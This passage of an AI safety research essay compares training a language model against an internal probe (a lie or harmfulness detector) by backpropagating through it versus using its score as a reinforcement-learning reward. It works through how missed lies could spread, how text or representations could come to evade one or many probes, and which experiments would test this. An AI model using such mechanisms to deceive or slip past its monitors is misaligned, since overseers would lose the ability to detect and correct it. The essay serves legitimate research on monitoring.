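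Du and colleagues didn't update the model's weights, so their selection can't distort its representation. *Beyond Imitation* does update the weights and rewards coherent latent reasoning as well as correct answers, but coherence isn't a concept such as harmfulness or cheating. None of these experiments trains a model on a concept probe that reads its continuous thoughts and then checks whether the original probe still works. Only the derivation supports the prediction that a detached score would damage that probe much as an attached one does.

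## Signal strength per update and the effect of longer training

In the continuous-thought example, reinforcement learning used four noisy thoughts to get the same push that backpropagating through the probe would have gotten from one. So even when the two methods agree on average, they can differ greatly in how many samples they need. Some critics of probe rewards think this difference in speed is the only one. They expect a probe used as a reward to suffer the same damage as one that training backpropagates through, only later.

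### What one rollout supplies

For a 500-token answer from a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, reinforcement learning in its basic form reduces the answer's scores to one number, the advantage, which multiplies the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability. Backpropagating through the readout computes a derivative for every entry of every scored token's activation, or about 2 million numbers (500 × 4,096). The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes differentiating through a probe as giving "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

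But the two million numbers are far from independent. For a linear probe, the derivative of every token's score is v. With the loss of Libon and colleagues, each token's derivative is either v or, if the score is already below −1, zero. Anyone who knows v can therefore reconstruct all two million numbers from 500 bits, one per token. A nonlinear probe's derivatives vary with the activation, but they aren't independent either, because the tokens of one answer usually have a lot in common.

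The direct route gives a strong signal because its update starts from v, which specifies how to change the activations to lower the score. Backpropagation then computes how each weight can move the activations along that direction. The reward route's gradient is also detailed, but it only describes how to make the text more or less likely, and the probe contributes only the multiplier on that gradient.

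Training can use more than one multiplier per answer. With the per-token weights of Fel and colleagues, a 500-token answer can have up to 500. Comparing rollouts within a group loses a little information, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves at most 30 independent numbers from 32 rollouts. Each update in the puzzle experiment used 512 rollouts in 16 groups, which gives at most 480 independent numbers, or 72,000 over 150 updates.

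Training produces many more scores than v has entries, so someone who also had the activations could estimate v by regression. Any protection the reward route gives the probe therefore comes from the fact that the update never performs this regression. It only uses each score to make the text that received it more or less likely.

### Noise in the two gradients

A gradient estimate can be right on average and still point in almost any direction in a single update. Its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average. Averaging over N independent rollouts divides the variance by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rollouts.

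The continuous-thought example had two coordinates and v = (2, 0). Each noisy thought gave an update of (−2, −2) or (−2, 2), which is always right in the first coordinate and random in the second. With 4,096 coordinates, each of the other 4,095 would get a random 2 or −2. The correct part of the update would have length 2, and the random part would have length 2√4095 ≈ 128. Averaging the updates from about 4,100 noisy thoughts would shrink the random part to the same length as the correct part. If training gave one total score to a chain of 500 such thoughts, this would take about two million chains, while backpropagation needs one.

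With ordinary text, the randomness is in the choice of words, so more rollouts would make the estimate of the policy gradient more accurate but would never recover the direct term.

Long answers add noise to the policy gradient. Suppose only one token in a 500-token answer affects the score. The advantage still multiplies the gradients of all 500. If those gradients are similar in size and unrelated in direction, the 499 irrelevant ones add up to a random vector about 22 times as long as the relevant one. Averaging over about 500 rollouts would shrink this noise to the length of the relevant gradient. Weighting each token only by the scores that come after it removes some of the noise, because the tokens after the relevant one no longer get credit or blame for it.

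A baseline can remove even more noise. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the model gave the harmful answer half the time and the probe scored it 2. The estimated policy gradient is 1 if the model samples the harmful answer and 0 if it samples the safe one. Subtracting the average score of 1 makes the estimate 0.5 in both cases, which removes the noise entirely. The estimate of the direct term is still 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the safe one. The direct route also has to sample a harmful answer before it can lower that answer's score, so if harmful answers are rare, most of its rollouts provide no information about them.

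### Speed and exploitation in image generators

Researchers have trained image generators on the same rewards with both backpropagation and policy gradients, and their measurements offer a parallel. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over a series of denoising steps. Each step operates on continuous numbers, so a gradient can run from a score of the finished image back through the steps to the model's weights. Training can instead treat each step as a sampled action and use a policy gradient.

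A separate network usually computes an image's score. One common choice is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which estimates how attractive people would find the image. The score of a fixed image doesn't depend on the generator's weights, so the gradient has no direct term of the kind that damages a probe. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, point out that in this case backpropagation and reinforcement learning estimate the same gradient on average if they use the same random sampling process, but differ in variance and memory use. The closest counterpart in language models is relaxed sampling with a frozen copy of the model as the scorer.

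Backpropagation generally raises the score faster. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that on FLUX, a large image generator, methods that backpropagate the reward changed the images noticeably within 30 training steps, while GRPO, a policy-gradient method, needed more than 100. The paper proposes a backpropagation method itself, and "noticeably" is a visual judgment, so the ratio is only a rough guide. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why policy gradients are slow, which is that the reward arrives only with the finished image, so the intermediate steps get no feedback and the gradient is noisy.

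Part of the gap depends on how well researchers implement the policy gradient. In the experiments in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), the plain version did poorly. Using the average reward for the same prompt as a baseline improved it, and PPO, which limits how far each update can move the model, reached the highest training reward.

Backpropagation also has a noise problem in these models. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the gradients that pass through the denoising process as noisy and the resulting training as unstable. Long chains are prone to this because each step multiplies the gradient. Over 50 steps, multiplying by 1.2 each time would make the gradient about 9,100 times as large, while multiplying by 0.8 would shrink it almost to zero. A probe that reads fixed text avoids most of this because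 its gradient passes through the encoder's layers but not through the generation of the answer. Backpropagation should therefore be steadier on a language model than on an image generator.

Faster training also exploited the reward model more. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, with two backpropagation methods and with DDPO, a policy-gradient method. The backpropagation methods reached high aesthetic scores, but their images matched the prompts much less well and became much less varied. DDPO never reached a comparable score.

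This fits the view that a policy gradient is just a slower optimizer. But because DDPO never reached the same score, we can't tell from this comparison whether it would have done the same damage at that score. Factors other than the gradient route also matter. Kang and colleagues' own method uses the reward model's gradient too, with a penalty for straying from the original generator, and they report that it reached high scores while keeping the images varied.

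The comparison in *ReDiF* had the opposite result on quality. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained "student" generators to produce in a few steps what a "teacher" produces in many, cutting 256 steps to 8 on small ImageNet images and 50 to 5 with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The reward was the similarity between the student's and teacher's final images, as measured by frozen image encoders. They trained one set of students on this reward with PPO and, as a control, another by backpropagating through it, with the same teacher, number of steps, prompts, training epochs and type of GPU.

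The PPO student for ImageNet trained in under four hours on one GPU. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The student's FID was about 18.7, compared with 35.0 for the teacher limited to 8 steps and 13.7 for the teacher with all 256. The student also beat the four strongest of the other retrained methods. Backpropagation was retrained too but was not among those four, so it presumably did worse than they did.

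The result doesn't make PPO the stronger optimizer, because several other things differed:

- Backpropagation through all the steps needs too much memory, so the researchers cut the gradient off after as many of the last steps as fit in 80 GB. The earliest steps got no gradient at all.
- The backpropagation runs followed a deterministic sampling process and the PPO runs a random one, so the two gradients no longer had to agree on average.
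- On ImageNet, the learning rate for backpropagation was a third of the rate for PPO. With Stable Diffusion, the rates were equal.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues also don't report the rewards that the backpropagated students reached. The FID is consistent with those students either failing to raise the reward or raising it by exploiting the encoders.

The researchers did find exploitation in the PPO runs. They had planned 20 epochs for the Stable Diffusion student, then continued one run to 50. The images stayed good for a few epochs past the planned 20, then got worse. By epoch 35, after only about 560 generated images at 16 per epoch, they had structured artifacts that the reward didn't penalize. An image encoder reduces an image to a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't capture every change, and the student drifted into changes that the encoders didn't capture. Runs with GRPO didn't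 degrade this way. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's penalty for moving away from the teacher, although they didn't test the penalty separately.

Another experiment by Tighkhorshid and colleagues illustrates a drawback of spreading one reward over many decisions. With the same number of updates, students with 16 steps did worse than students with 8 on every quality measure, and their results varied more between runs. There were only two 16-step runs, and the researchers think that these hadn't converged and that the longer process needs more training.

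A policy gradient can quickly exploit a fixed reward model outside the trained network. Critics of probe rewards expect the same to happen with a readout inside the network.

### The case for a slower route to the same result

The critics argue that reinforcement learning was invented for objectives without a usable gradient and can optimize them. They also object to treating the policy and its activations as separate, because the activations produce the text, and the model then reads that text, which produces later activations. If the probe misses a lie, for whatever reason, and the rollout gets the benefit of lying without the penalty, training reinforces that rollout. On this view, the good results so far come from runs that were too short for such rollouts to appear.

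In their example, a lie detector misses so few lies that only one in every 10,000 sampled answers is an undetected lie. A run of 50 updates with 32 answers each samples 1,600 answers and has about a 15% chance of including at least one missed lie. A run with 76,800 rollouts, as in the puzzle experiment, would include seven or eight on average. A short run could therefore end without sampling any missed lies for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

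Once missed lies appear, they can spread quickly. In the simplified model used earlier, each round of training multiplies the probability of an answer by e raised to its reward. If a missed lie earns 1 more than any other answer, the share of missed lies rises from 0.01% to 1.5% after five rounds and 69% after ten. If they started 100,000 times rarer, at one in a billion, they would become the majority after 21 rounds, which is only slightly more than twice as long.

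Standardizing the rewards within a group helps rare answers further. If one rollout out of 32 earns more than the rest, and the rest are equal, its standardized advantage is √31 ≈ 5.6, however small the difference in reward. (Tighkhorshid and colleagues cap advantages at 5 to limit the effect of such outliers.)

The critics also argue from mathematics that reinforcement learning can find a strategy that appears only once in 10,000 attempts. If it couldn't, they say, a model without such training should be able to match the trained model's best mathematical results within 10,000 attempts, which they find implausible. The comparison is fair as far as rarity goes, since training can reinforce partial successes and build on them without having to find a complete strategy by chance.

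The outcome depends on how rare the missed lie is and on how much more reward it gets than an honest answer. If the difference were 0.1 instead of 1, the lie would take about 92 rounds to spread to half of the answers. If there were no difference, training would not favor it. In the puzzle experiment, honest play could already earn the full reward, so peeking undetected could not have increased it. The experiment is therefore a good test of what a gradient through the score does to a probe, but a weak test of the claim that a model won't learn to evade the probe.

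In the puzzle, peeking almost disappeared within ten updates with both methods. But the critics also worry that a slow optimizer could remove lies slowly, which would give the model more time to explore ways of evading detection.

### Selecting texts and selecting activations

Defenders of the reward route can accept nearly all of this. After ten rounds in the example, most of the model's answers are lies that the probe misses. They reply that training has selected texts that escape the probe, but hasn't changed the activations produced by the texts that the probe used to catch.

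A probe monitoring the finished model would miss most of its lies in either case, but the way to fix it differs. If the text is unchanged and only its representation has changed, a new probe fitted to the old labelled examples may work. If the model has learned a new kind of lie, those examples don't include it, so someone has to recognize and label it before a new probe can learn to detect it.

Reinforcement learning selects among texts because the text is what varies within a group of rollouts. All the rollouts come from the same weights, so unless there is dropout or other noise inside the network, two identical answers have identical activations, scores and advantages. The update can therefore favor one text over another, but not one representation of a text over another representation of the same text. Backpropagating through the readout doesn't need this variation, because the derivative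 gives the effect of changing the activations even in ways that no rollout has produced.

If a frozen copy supplies the score, the reply holds however long training runs, because only a change in the text can raise the reward. The critics' convergence argument still applies, but training converges on text that scores well with the frozen copy. The long frozen-copy runs by Fel and colleagues are consistent with this: the answers became useless while the probe stayed accurate on fixed text.

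The reply is weaker when the model being trained scores its own output, because the reward for a given text then changes as the encoder changes. Convergence theorems usually assume a fixed reward, so nobody, including the defenders, can use them to settle whether reinforcement learning will reach the same solution as the direct route.

A small example shows how long training could matter in this case. Suppose lying earns a bonus of 1 and costs a penalty equal to the probe's score. While the score is 2, lying loses 1 overall, so training makes it rarer. Now suppose that training on other things has moved the activations until the same lie scores 0.5. Lying gains 0.5, and training starts to reinforce it. What follows depends on how the weight changes that make the lie more likely affect its score:

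- If they happen to lower the score, the lie becomes more profitable as it spreads, and its score keeps falling.
- If they happen to raise the score, the penalty grows until lying no longer pays, and the process stops near a score of 1.

This process doesn't follow the gradient of the probe's score, yet in the first case the same text ends up scoring much lower than it did originally. Longer training gives drift more time to reach the point where lying increases the total reward. In Wong and colleagues' runs, a self-scored penalty shifted the representation only after cheating had become common, which fits this pattern but doesn't establish the cause.

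The derivation therefore shows that a single policy gradient has no component toward a new representation of the same text, and that when a frozen copy does the scoring, no amount of training creates a reward for one. Neither the derivation nor the existing experiments show how far a self-scored reward can shift the representation in the long run. Fel and colleagues' longest runs, of up to 1,000 updates, used a frozen copy, and their self-scored puzzle runs lasted 150 updates. Wong and colleagues trained with self-scored penalties for up to 400 steps, but they didn't compare this with backpropagating through the readout.

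The view that the reward route is merely slower can be tested with longer runs. On harmful requests, 50 updates of the direct route lowered the original probe's AUROC by at least 0.23. If a self-scored reward worked 100 times more slowly, the same damage would take 5,000 updates, and none of these runs lasted that long. A useful test would train for that long on a task where undetected cheating earns much more reward than honest work, and would regularly apply the original probe to the same fixed texts. It would also need an equally long run without the probe penalty. If both runs damaged the probe equally, ordinary drift would be enough to explain the damage. If the penalized run damaged it more, that would be evidence that selection eventually affects the representation as well as the text.

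### Evading one probe or many

Another conjecture reverses the usual ranking of the two methods. Backpropagating through a probe may break only that probe, because the gradient pushes the activations along one direction. With a reward, the model has to find text that gets a low score, and many probes may score such text as harmless.

The conjecture is right to the extent that text which escapes one probe tends to escape the others. For example, suppose harmful answers have activation (3, 3) and benign ones have (1, 1). Probe A measures the first number, probe B measures the second, and each raises an alarm above 2. Backpropagating through probe A moves the harmful answers to (1, 3), which probe B still detects. With probe A's score as the reward, the model might find two kinds of harmful text that escape probe A: euphemisms, with activation (1, 1), and text with an odd layout, with activation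 (1, 3). Both earn the same reward, so training reinforces both. If 80% of the answers that escape probe A are euphemisms, probe B misses that 80% too.

Using a probe's score as a reward could also make harmful text harder for people and other models to recognize, because text optimized to score as harmless might look harmless to them too. When backpropagating through the probe changes only the representation, they can still read the harmful text.

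The direct route can damage more than the probe it targets. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, it also damaged old probes at many other layers. At the same layer, pushing against one probe's direction lowers the score of any other probe whose direction overlaps with it. Newly fitted linear probes still worked, so the damage was broad but not complete.

There is less evidence about the reward route. The probes that Wehner and Fritz held out of training still worked well after both probe-ranked preference training and a direct penalty, so neither method degraded them enough to compare the two. A proper test would train on one probe by each route until the model evades it, then apply many held-out probes to both a fixed set of texts and the trained model's own answers. Using only the fixed set would favor the reward route, because it would leave out the answers the model had learned to write.
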